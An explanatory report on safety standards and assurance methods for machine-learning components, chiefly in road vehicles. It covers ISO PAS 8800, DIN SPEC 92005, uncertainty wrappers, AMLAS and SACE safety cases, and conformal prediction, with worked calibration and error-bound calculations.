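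ISO 21448 covers hazards of this second kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". These hazards remain when everything works as designed but the design cannot cope with a situation. Engineers call the weakness a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstances that expose it a *triggering condition*. In Tempe, the insufficiency was a path predictor that could not handle changes in an object's classification, and the triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The standard applies to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, such as emergency braking and automated driving.

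ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, tailors or extends ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of AI elements in vehicles, and builds on ISO 21448 to address their insufficiencies. Unlike ISO 21448, it also covers AI that does not interpret the surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It borrows parts of its framework from TR 5469 but does not use that report's technology classes.

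PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, so manufacturers follow it voluntarily. ISO sells the full text but publishes the contents pages and introduction for free. Clause 9, on deriving safety requirements, includes a subclause of about three pages on requirements "to manage uncertainty" and another of about one page on metrics, measurements and threshold design. The headings show that ISO treats uncertainty as a source of safety requirements, but not whether the component must report its uncertainty or whether anyone must check that the reported uncertainty is calibrated. "Uncertainty" in the heading could also refer to what engineers do not know about the road.

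A universal limit on calibration error is unlikely. ISO says in the introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure an acceptably low risk in every case, because uses of AI differ so much and the technology changes quickly. Each project has to argue for its own system's safety and justify its own numbers.

### From a vehicle-level target to a detector

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows how a project might arrive at such numbers, using the example of a camera component that detects stop signs. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO committee responsible for PAS 8800.

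The derivation starts with a safety analysis of the vehicle, which sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this number by the number of signs the vehicle will meet over that distance to get a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they then work out how many detections the vehicle needs, and at what distance from the sign, to stop comfortably. Hawkins arrives at a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A further requirement limits errors in a sign's position to 1.2 metres.

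The percentage in the requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits false detections in up to 99% of frames, which can hardly be the intention. It could be a performance requirement that the component correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. It could also be a requirement on output confidence, that the component never assign more than 99% confidence to a sign that is not there. The 95% requirement for real signs makes the performance reading more plausible, but a tester would need to know which reading is meant.

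Hawkins then translates the vehicle's needs into a measure that developers can use in training. The component must reach a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90, including in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. To calculate average precision, testers rank all detections by confidence and track how many are right as they move down the list. A detection is right only if its box overlaps the sign's true position closely enough. The measure uses the confidence figures only to rank detections, so it rewards discrimination, and a badly calibrated detector can pass.

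None of the other requirements in the example calls for calibrated confidence. Hawkins lists many provisions of PAS 8800 with "shall", on matters such as tracing each requirement to its source, analysing the data for weaknesses and giving every test a pass or fail criterion. Hawkins notes that the example leaves out some requirements of PAS 8800, so the full specification may contain one for calibrated confidence. Still, the example shows that an expert can take a perception component from vehicle-level target to verification without testing its calibration.

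### A worked example for a pedestrian detector

The same steps can produce requirements for a pedestrian detector, as this example with invented numbers shows. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, braking within the limits of the Uber vehicle, needs 42 metres to stop. Processing takes up another 8 metres, so the car must decide to brake while the person is at least 50 metres away. The detector works at up to 70 metres. That leaves 20 metres, or one second, in which a camera taking ten frames a second provides ten chances to detect the person.

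Suppose the safety analysis permits one missed person in 10,000 encounters, and the car responds if the detector finds the person in at least five of the ten frames. If the detector succeeds in each frame with probability $q$, independently of the other frames, the probability of missing the person is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{10}{i} q^i (1-q)^{10-i}$$

If $q$ is 90%, the car misses about 1.5 people in 10,000, which is too many. At 91%, it misses about 0.8 in 10,000. The requirement on the component could therefore read, "The detector shall find a person on the car's planned path in at least 91% of frames between 70 and 50 metres."

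Errors in successive frames are again unlikely to be independent, since a detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss the same person in the next. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that the detector finds in only 20% of frames. The car misses about 97% of these people, and its overall miss rate rises to about 10 in 10,000, ten times the permitted rate. Yet the average detection rate per frame falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. To control this risk, the requirement has to apply separately to groups such as people with bicycles or people in dark clothing at night.

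Confidence becomes useful when the detector is unsure. The designers have to decide how probable a person on the path must be before the car brakes hard. If hitting someone causes harm $C_h$, a needless emergency stop causes harm $C_s$, and $p$ is the probability that braking is necessary, then braking is the better choice whenever

$$p \, C_h > (1-p) \, C_s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_h}$$

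If a collision is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above 1%. Uber's one-second delay addressed the same trade-off, but it applied equally to doubtful and near-certain hazards.

This rule requires calibrated probabilities because its threshold is based on the harms, not on trial and error with the detector's scores. If objects with a reported probability of 0.5% turn out to be people on the path 5% of the time, the car will fail to brake in cases where it should.

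Calibrated figures for single frames are not enough either. Suppose the detector reports a 35% probability of a person in each of ten frames, and software combines the reports as independent evidence, starting from even odds. The combined odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.35}{0.65}\right)^{10} \approx 0.002$$

or a probability of about 0.2%, well below the braking threshold. But if all ten frames show essentially the same blurred shape, they contain little more information than one frame, and the true probability is still close to 35%. The car would drive on towards an object that is a person about one time in three.

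A requirement on confidence must therefore apply to the figure the car acts on. For this car, it might require that fewer than 1% of the tracked objects given less than a 1% probability of being a person on the path turn out to be one. The developers would have to show this separately for objects at night, people with bicycles, and objects whose class has just changed. By the rule of three, finding no person on the path among about 300 independent objects in each group would support the claim with 95% confidence.

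Even this requirement would not have been enough in Tempe. It could have exposed the path predictions that followed a change of class, but only if someone had thought to test those cases as a group. The developers would still have needed separate requirements to retain an object's history and to brake when the figure crossed the threshold.

### The revision of PAS 8800

ISO plans to replace PAS 8800 with a series of standards. It marked the specification for revision in February 2026. It first considered splitting the document into parts of the same rank, but abandoned those proposals, including, in March, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements. Both are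 at an early stage, and PAS 8800 is still on sale.

Part 2 will apply to every kind of AI technology, while later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Requirements on confidence figures would fit better in a later part, since many kinds of AI do not output such figures. In June 2026 the same ISO subcommittee separately started two technical reports, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Technical reports set no requirements, so if ISO describes calibration metrics only there, manufacturers will have a common way to measure calibration but will not have to achieve it.

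### Aviation

In aviation, a person often receives the output directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance on two levels of machine learning applications. Level 1 covers applications that enhance human capabilities. The paper also covers *learning assurance*, which concerns evidence about how developers trained and tested a model, and *explainability*, which concerns what people can understand about its outputs. A crew might want to know both why a system produced an output and how likely that output is to be wrong, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, a landing aid could show that it identified a runway by its markings without showing that such identifications are wrong one time in five. A rule meant to tell pilots how likely an output is to be wrong must explicitly require that information.

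Neither EASA's guidance nor its current proposal legally requires that the crew be told how reliable an output is. The concept paper is guidance, so its recommendations are not binding. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which EASA drafted in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), and accepted comments for three months. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a first step, with a second proposal to follow for individual areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed it as a proposal, alongside a proposed third issue of the concept paper.

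The automotive approach relies on software to respond to uncertainty. In Hawkins's example, the detector's output goes to software that decides whether to stop, and the driver never sees it. Engineers can set a threshold for that software and test it on thousands of recorded encounters. A confidence figure for a flight crew must also arrive early enough for the crew to read it and act. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second rarely has that much time, and in the Tempe crash the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

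## DIN SPEC 92005: a standard written for uncertainty estimates

TR 5469 has a few sentences on output confidence, and PAS 8800 has about three pages on managing uncertainty. DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), better known as DIN SPEC 92005, is entirely about uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification* is the collective name for methods that estimate how uncertain a model's outputs are. The 46-page document is in English and free to download from DIN.

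DIN SPEC 92005 is a standard only in a loose sense. IABG initiated the work, as Kulaga recounts, and a consortium wrote and approved the text. *AI at work* (2021) notes of an earlier series of DIN SPECs that such documents do not have the status of a standard but can serve as a basis for one. Companies follow DIN SPEC 92005 voluntarily.

### The twelve headings of clause 7

The core of the document is clause 7, "Requirements and recommendations". It has twelve headings on less than four pages, so most items can be no longer than a short paragraph. DIN's contents page does not mark which items are requirements and which are recommendations, and neither does the published account by Michael Kläs, a researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) and deputy chairman of the consortium behind DIN SPEC 92005. Both sources do show which subjects the consortium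 chose, and research by Kläs's group, which uses many of the same terms, helps to explain them.

The first heading is "System dependencies" and the last is "System integration". An uncertainty estimate depends on the surrounding system because what counts as an error depends on what the system has to do. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) defines uncertainty as the probability of one specific kind of failure, such as reading a speed limit sign as a stop sign. A function that only has to stop the car at stop signs could ignore a mix-up between two speed limits, so it would need a different uncertainty estimate from the same network than a function that has to tell speed limits apart.

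"Situation awareness", "Sources" and "Factors" concern where the uncertainty comes from. An estimate is situation-aware if it changes with the circumstances of each output. The simplest alternative is a constant figure, such as the average error rate from testing. Kläs's group distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: the model's general limits, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope. Factors are measurable circumstances that affect uncertainty, such as rain or dirt on the lens.

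The properties "Separation of concerns" and "Agnosticism" could have the largest practical effect. In the group's research, separation of concerns means that an independent component estimates the uncertainty, and a model-agnostic method treats the network as a black box. Developers could still rely on softmax figures or an ensemble if DIN only recommended these properties, but not if it made both mandatory. Clause 6 describes both model-specific and model-agnostic methods, which suggests that the consortium did not mean to exclude model-specific ones.

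Two headings deal with human understanding, one for the results and one for the approach. A doctor needs to know what an uncertainty of 2% means for the sample being examined, while an assessor needs to know how the developers arrived at that figure.

The remaining headings are "Statistical confidence", "Calibration" and "Overconfidence". A six-page annex covers calibration metrics and methods for correcting poor calibration. The annex is informative, so it sets no requirements, and its title calls the metrics and methods "exemplary".

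### How an uncertainty wrapper works

DIN SPEC 92005 ends with two use cases, a drone landing and the recognition of traffic signs. The traffic-sign example uses an *uncertainty wrapper*, a method that Kläs and Sembach introduced in 2019. The method fits the headings of clause 7 well, which is unsurprising because Kläs helped lead the consortium. Kläs admits to being "somewhat biased" in recommending the document.

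A wrapper is a separate model around the network. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how developers build one. They first choose factors that could affect the network's errors and find a way to measure each, such as a rain sensor. They then run the network on labelled cases and train a decision tree to sort the cases by these factors into groups with similar error rates. The tree might split the cases first by rain, then by glare, then by distance to the sign, and each final group is called a leaf.

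Next, the developers sort new, representative cases into the leaves and count the errors in each. Suppose the leaf for dry weather, no glare and a nearby sign receives 1,000 cases, of which the network gets 5 wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be higher, and the test could have been lucky. The wrapper therefore reports an upper bound. At 95% confidence, this is the error rate $p$ at which a result of 5 or fewer errors would have a probability of only 5%:

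$$\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{1000}{i} p^i (1-p)^{1000-i} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx 1.05\%$$

When the car later approaches a sign in these conditions, the wrapper reports an uncertainty of 1.05%. For a leaf without any errors, the same calculation gives the rule of three. The bound moves closer to the observed rate as the leaf receives more data:

| Errors in the leaf | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
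|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 2.35% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 50 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.63% |

The wrapper thus derives an output confidence from a performance interval. An interval for nearby signs in dry weather gives some information about the sign ahead, and accounting for more factors would give more. But each additional split leaves fewer cases per leaf, which raises the bounds.

The 95% confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. If a tree has 20 leaves, the probability that all 20 bounds are high enough is only about 36%. Developers can raise the confidence level to 99.9%, which increases that probability to about 98% but also increases the bound in the example from 1.05% to about 1.6%.

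This caution conflicts with calibration in the strict sense. If the true error rate in the example is 0.5%, outputs with a stated confidence of 98.95% are right 99.5% of the time. A calibration metric counts that gap as an error, although it is on the safe side. Kläs's group therefore reports overconfidence separately, as the part of the calibration error that comes from understating the error rate. A standard that set one limit for calibration error in both directions would penalise a wrapper for the margin that makes it safe to rely on.

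### Three tests

Gerber and colleagues tested a wrapper on pedestrian detection in a driving simulator, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away and weather drawn from ten years of German records. They used about 400,000 cases to calibrate the wrapper at 99.99% confidence and another 400,000 to evaluate it. Its Brier score was 0.122, compared with 0.203 for always reporting the average success rate. Miscalibration accounted for 0.0007 of the score, and overconfidence for less than a millionth.

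The tree's estimates jump at the boundary between two leaves. If the tree splits at 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get a very different estimate from one at 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five methods with smoother transitions. The best of them, a random forest that averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree, at 0.119. However, 0.113 of that was miscalibration, and about half of the miscalibration was overconfidence. Choosing by total score alone would therefore favour the forest, even though its estimates are much less safe to rely on than the tree's.

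Groß and colleagues' traffic sign test used 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached a sign in Germany. They added nine simulated defects, including darkness, haze and a steamed-up lens. The network misread 7.9% of the test images. In series of ten images, taking a majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the errors to 5.6% on average and to 3.7% by the tenth image. The wrapper then estimated the uncertainty of the vote, using additional factors such as the share of earlier images that agreed with the result. In 65.9% of cases, it gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the uncertainty, at 99.9% confidence.

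The researchers compared this wrapper with three simple rules for combining the uncertainties of single images:

| Uncertainty of the majority vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper with factors from the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the uncertainties treats the images as independent, although the same dirt covers the sign in all of them. The result is therefore far too low, and this rule was the most overconfident. Taking the highest uncertainty almost eliminated overconfidence, but the estimates were so pessimistic that a car using them would often slow down unnecessarily.

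The third test, reported in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), used blood samples from 100 healthy donors. A laboratory instrument shines lasers on the cells one at a time, and small neural networks use the resulting signals to identify four types of immune cell. The wrapper gives an uncertainty for each cell, and the researchers added these up to get a range for a cell type's share of the sample. Suppose a network classifies 2,000 of 10,000 cells as lymphocytes with 2% uncertainty each, and the other 8,000 as something else with 1% uncertainty each. Up to 40 of the 2,000 may be wrong and up to 80 lymphocytes may be among the rest, so the range for the lymphocyte share is 19.6% to 20.8%.

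The ranges usually included the share experts had determined by hand, and they tended to be wider where the network was further off. In one sample, the wide range pointed to a mistake by the experts, whose labels were less accurate than the network's. In another, the network was wrong and the range was too narrow to include the true share. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that the calibration data may be the cause. The almost 2.3 million cell measurements came from only 33 people, and cells from one sample are not independent.

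The traffic-sign test has a similar weakness. Its calibration data came from 392 original series, each copied under 28 simulated settings, so many cases show the same physical sign. The stated confidence of 99.9% is therefore probably too high.

### Rare and unfamiliar situations

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a related method that estimates a component's reliability in each situation from test or field data. The paper applies it to an object detector and a set of American street images. The detector found 65% of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases, a wrapper would have to report a chance of missing a person well above the observed 77%, since the 95% upper bound is about 91%. The detector missed the only truck in the foggy night images, so the bound there would be 100%.

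These figures are useful only if the system recognises the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some of the clear-day results to foggy dawns, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved, and even a small share of misplaced results had a visible effect. A faulty fog sensor could distort a wrapper's estimates in the same way. The tree also separates only situations that its factors describe. If no factor identifies people pushing bicycles, the wrapper gives them the same figure as everyone else in the leaf.

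Inputs from outside the intended scope are harder still, because the calibration data contain no such cases. A complete wrapper therefore also estimates the probability that the system has left its scope. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector for Germany whose car crosses into France, or that meets stop signs with a new design. Since nobody knows the error rate in such cases, the calculation assumes that the component always fails there. If $u$ is the upper bound within the scope and $s$ the probability of being outside it, the total is

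$$u(1-s) + s$$

The bound of 1.05% and a 2% chance of being outside the scope give a total of about 3%. Two thirds of this now comes from $s$, an estimate about future changes on the road, and the rest from the statistics in the leaves. The developers in the example base $s$ on vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which sign designs have changed.

None of the three tests covers this part of the method, because the pedestrian, traffic-sign and blood-cell studies all used data that represented the intended scope. Their results show how well wrappers handle rain, distance and overlapping cell types, but not what happens when a network trained on traffic signs is given an image of something else.

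Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a check that compares signals inside the network with those from the training data and gives a higher score when the statistical distance between them is larger. In one experiment, ten batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11, while ten batches of photographed house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00. The contrast was smaller for a person detector, with batches of ordinary photographs scoring at most 0.15 and batches from another collection of street scenes scoring about 0.45.

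House numbers are an easy test because they look very different from most traffic signs. The check also runs on batches of images, with 50 per batch during calibration. An operator could use it to detect that a fleet has been encountering unfamiliar signs all morning, but a car that encounters a single redesigned stop sign has to decide what to do before it has collected a batch.

### From the DIN SPEC to ISO/IEC TS 25223

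ISO/IEC are preparing an international successor, the technical specification TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. The project was registered on 6 August 2024. A joint working group on functional safety and AI systems runs it, according to ISO/IEC's entry in the German project register. The group has prepared a draft, but ISO/IEC still list the project as an approved work item, one of the earliest stages.

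The outline in BSI's proposal notice of the same name closely follows the German document, with clauses on terms, applications and approaches, and the requirements again in clause 7. The proposed scope is wider, covering AI systems in general and all stages of their life cycle. The proposers justify the requirements by the need for "objectively verifiable criteria".

The TS 25223 proposers also list nine related standards and projects, including TR 5469 and TS 22440, and state that uncertainty quantification "is not considered there in detail". They have an interest in finding such a gap, but the statement is fair to TR 5469, which calls for careful calibration without naming a metric or a limit. TS 25223 may not fill the gap completely, because the plan again puts the supplementary explanations and use cases in informative annexes. A mandatory test of calibration would therefore have to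 be in clause 7.

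## Safety cases: using a confidence output as evidence

Until a standard contains such a test, a manufacturer who wants to rely on a confidence output has to argue for it in a safety case.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a *claim*, such as that a camera component detects pedestrians well enough for a particular car. An *argument* breaks the claim into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough to support with *evidence*, such as a test report. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without proof, for example that the car drives only by day. If an assumption is false, the argument no longer supports the claim, however good the evidence is.

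*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends building safety cases from patterns, which are ready-made arguments with blanks for the details of a system. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but an argument that was sound for one system can be dangerous when reused for another.

Their patterns are part of AMLAS, the main safety case method for learned components, which the University of York published as free guidance. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of documentation produced by the process. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published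 cases for a satellite that detects wildfires and for software that advises on sepsis treatment.

### Output confidence in AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) write in Note 38 of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that in some cases the model can give the system "a value representing its confidence in the output". The note concerns monitoring during operation. Notes in AMLAS only clarify, so a developer can follow the method without any confidence output.

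AMLAS requires the system to monitor the model's outputs and internal states for errors, and to stay acceptably safe despite the errors that developers predict. The model's safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness, but AMLAS does not require them to cover calibration.

The deployment pattern requires developers to show that monitoring will identify *any* behaviour that could violate a safety requirement. This claim is hard to support with a confidence monitor, since one that catches 90% of errors does not satisfy it as literally worded. The claim becomes achievable if the safety requirement is a rate, such as at most one missed pedestrian in 10,000, because a single undetected error would not by itself violate the requirement.

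AMLAS also includes an example that uses a model's scores without calling them confidence. A system for eye disease marks patients as urgent when a score exceeds a threshold, and the developers adjust the threshold until they find the balance between missed patients and false alarms acceptable. As with the switch that stops the robot arm, the scores must discriminate between the cases but don't need to be calibrated.

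SACE, the companion method, covers the whole autonomous system. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), requires designers to consider runtime monitoring at every level of the design and recommends that the monitor be independent of the component it monitors. A network's own softmax figure fits that recommendation poorly because it comes from the component being monitored.

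SACE's hazard analysis compares the state of the world with what the system believes about it. In the office robot example, the robot believes either that there is an object in its path or that there isn't. The table has no row for a robot that is 60% sure an object is there. Developers who use output confidence would have to add such rows and decide what the robot should do in each. SACE does cover confident errors through the prompt "Erroneous but Credible", which analysts use to look for information that is wrong but believable.

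UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is a standard for assessing the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human intervention. UL publishes the standard's scope and principles and sells the rest. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard lists topics that every safety case must address. It requires some specific items, such as a log of hazards, but leaves most methods to the manufacturer. For example, "any reasonable approach" to finding the hazards can be acceptable. Under these principles, a manufacturer can offer a confidence output as evidence, and the assessor judges whether the argument that relies on it is sound.

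### The rejection argument

The most natural use of a confidence output in a safety case is to argue that undetected errors stay below a target because the system rejects low-confidence outputs. Sicking and colleagues give a suitable example from manufacturing, in which a model inspects the surface of each product and sends uncertain cases to a human expert. The requirement is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the plant with a defect.

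Suppose the plant makes a million products, of which 10,000 are defective, so that fewer than 100 defective ones may get out. The model ships a product without further inspection only if it is at least 99.99% confident that the product is sound. The share of all products that leave the plant with a defect is

$$D = a\,e_a + (1-a)\,e_f$$

where $a$ is the share of products the model ships by itself, $e_a$ is the share of those that are defective, and $e_f$ is the share of the remaining products that are defective and get past the inspectors.

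| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Products shipped at 99.99% confidence are defective at most once in 10,000, in every operating condition | Labelled products from each condition | A good average hides a bad production line |
| The model is confident about enough of the sound products | Share of products above the threshold | Almost everything goes to the inspectors |
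| The inspectors find nearly all defects in the products they receive | Defective products slipped into their normal work | Fatigue and time pressure |
| Unfamiliar products go to the inspectors | Trials with new materials and new kinds of defect | The model is confident about things it has never seen |

If the model ships 900,000 products and its confidence is calibrated at the threshold, up to 90 of them are defective, which is within the target. The inspectors receive the other 100,000 products, about 9,910 of which are defective. If they miss 1% of those defects, another 99 defective products leave the plant, and the total could reach 189, almost twice the limit. A safety case that examined only the model would leave out those 99, which are more than half the total. To keep the total below 100, the inspectors could miss at most nine defects, or about one in 1,100.

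Engineers can test the first sub-claim without calibration. They can fix the threshold, collect 30,000 products that the model would ship, and have experts check them. If the experts find no defects, the rule of three supports the claim with 95% confidence. Calibration lets the plant move the threshold later. Sicking and colleagues want estimates that let the plant "flexibly maximize the degree of automated quality inspection", which requires those estimates to be right at thresholds other than the one tested.

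Developers must not choose the confidence threshold using the same data they later present as evidence. If they try many thresholds and keep one that happened to let no defects through, it will probably perform worse on new data. AMLAS already addresses this by requiring verification data that the development team has never seen.

The claim is harder to support if it must hold "in every operating condition." Suppose two production lines each supply half of the shipped products, with 0.2 defects per 10,000 products on the first and 1.8 on the second. The average is 1 in 10,000, as claimed. If the plant moves all production to the second line, the number of defective products shipped rises from 90 to 162, even though the model has not changed.

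Testing every condition separately soon becomes impossible. In an AMLAS example, 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Supporting a limit of one error in 10,000 for each combination would take about 500 million error-free test images in total. Developers therefore have to merge conditions and explain in the safety case why the merged ones are alike. Similarly, a draft standard on testing neural networks for robustness (ISO/IEC, 2025) allows testers to divide the domain of use into regions, but they must justify the division and check each region against its own threshold.

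Weak discrimination does not make the argument false. If only 30% of products exceed the threshold, the model passes at most 30 defective ones, but inspectors must examine 700,000 products instead of 100,000. This saves the plant little work and makes the third sub-claim harder to believe.

A moving car needs a fallback that works immediately, unlike a product that can wait on a shelf until someone inspects it. Hawkins and colleagues cite an observation that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 700 metres in that time. They also point out that handovers tend to happen in difficult situations, when the person has had little recent practice. The sub-claim that low confidence leads to a human driver taking over is therefore weak unless the car can first slow down or stop by itself.

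### Unfamiliar inputs and the limit they set

Suppose 1,000 of the million products have a new coating, 100 of those are defective, and the model ships all 1,000 with high confidence. Those 100 defective products use up the whole allowance. The tests behind the first sub-claim would not reveal this, because the test data included no products with that coating.

SACE treats operation outside the system's permitted conditions as a separate problem. Developers must define those conditions, show that the system recognises their boundary, and prepare a strategy for minimising risk outside them. The system can recognise the boundary too late, miss it, or switch rapidly between reporting "inside" and "outside". Often it cannot measure the boundary directly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that may drive only up to a certain intensity of rain and uses the fast setting of its automatic wipers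 as a substitute measurement. This works because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. A confidence output is another substitute, but it has no such safety margin, because confidence is not guaranteed to fall before the model receives inputs unlike its training data.

When Kläs and colleagues reviewed published assurance cases in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, they found that existing structures treated testing and runtime uncertainty estimation as separate activities. Their own calculation, the one for the stop-sign detector, joins the two: the error bound $u$ comes from tests, and the probability $s$ of being outside the intended scope comes from operation. To meet a target $T$, the developers need

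$$u(1-s) + s \le T$$

Therefore $s$ cannot exceed $T$, and more testing cannot make up for a poor estimate of $s$. If the target is one failure in 1,000, the system may be outside its scope in at most one case in 1,000, even if it never errs within scope. If it is outside in one case in 2,000, the bound for errors within scope must also be about 1 in 2,000, and showing this takes about 6,000 trials without an error.

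The assumption that the component always fails outside its scope is deliberately pessimistic. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could justify a lower estimated failure rate, but only if its developers can show how often it works on inputs they did not anticipate. After testing it on examples they have thought of, they still have to argue that unanticipated inputs will be no harder to detect.

### Conformal prediction

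Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. That rate is mathematically guaranteed, which supports part of this argument. The method works with any trained model, even a badly calibrated one.

The simplest version needs $n$ labelled cases that played no part in the training. To get sets that contain the truth at least 95% of the time, developers proceed as follows:

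1. For each case, they compute a score of how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the softmax share of the true answer.
2. They sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. They take the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1) \times 0.95 \rceil$ as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, they include every answer whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

With 999 cases, $k$ is 950. If the 950th score is 0.90, the set contains every answer with a softmax share of at least 10%. The character on the number plate has shares of 84% for 8, 11% for B and 4% for 3, so the output is "8 or B".

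The guarantee rests on a short argument. If the new case is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 950 is therefore at least 95%, and whenever it is, the set includes the true answer. In general, for a permitted error rate $\alpha$ and $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$,

$$P(\text{true answer in the set}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

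"Of the same kind" here means what statisticians call *exchangeable*, which is that every order of the old and new cases is equally probable. Random draws from one stable population are exchangeable, but successive video frames of the same sign are not, nor are summer images followed by winter ones. A verification set that focuses on difficult conditions, as AMLAS recommends, would not be exchangeable with cases from normal operation, because it deliberately differs from them. A developer who wants both such a verification set and exchangeable data therefore needs two data sets.

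The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With the 999 cases they have, the long-run rate will usually lie between about 94% and 96%. With 99 cases, it can easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%.

For a safety case, the larger difficulty is that the guarantee covers the average case. If the sets miss the truth in 5% of all cases, nothing prevents the misses from falling in one subgroup. For a subgroup that makes up a share $g$ of all cases, the rate of sets containing the truth can be as low as

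$$1 - \frac{0.05}{g}$$

or zero if this is negative. For a tenth of all cases, 95% on average is compatible with 50% in the subgroup, and for a twentieth, with 0%. Less extreme patterns are more plausible. If the sets contain the truth for 97% of ordinary pedestrians, and people pushing bicycles make up 4% of the total, an overall rate of 95% leaves those people with 47%.

Developers can fix this by calibrating each group separately, if the system can identify which group a case belongs to. Each group then needs its own data, with at least 19 cases for a rate of 95% and at least 9,999 for a rate of 99.99%. With fewer cases, the method has to include every possible answer.

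The average error rate can also mislead anyone who builds a rejection rule on these sets. Suppose the system acts when the set contains a single answer and passes the case on otherwise. Of 1,000 cases, 800 have single-answer sets, and 50 have sets that miss the truth. If all 50 misses are single-answer sets, which is quite possible because larger sets are more likely to include the truth, 6.25% of the system's actions are wrong, even though only 5% of all sets miss the truth.

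The guarantee does hold for wrong actions as a share of *all* cases, which is the measure the factory needs. If the model ships a product only when the set contains "sound" alone, then the set for every defective product it ships omits the correct label. Setting the permitted rate of such omissions at 1 in 20,000 therefore limits the first term of the equation, $a\,e_a$, to half the target. This requires at least 19,999 labelled products and leaves the other half of the target to cover inspectors' errors and unfamiliar products.

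### When the data change

Both calibration and conformal prediction tie the safety case to the data that the developers collected, and even a small change in use can make that data unrepresentative. In an ISO/IEC example, a German speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women is used where 80% of the speakers are men. The voices are no different from those in the test, but the proportion of men is higher.

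Suppose that a recogniser's outputs with 90% confidence are right 84% of the time for men and 96% of the time for women. If half of these outputs are for men and half for women, they are right 90% of the time, so the recogniser is calibrated at that confidence level. If 80% are for men, they are right 86.4% of the time, and the error rate is more than a third higher.

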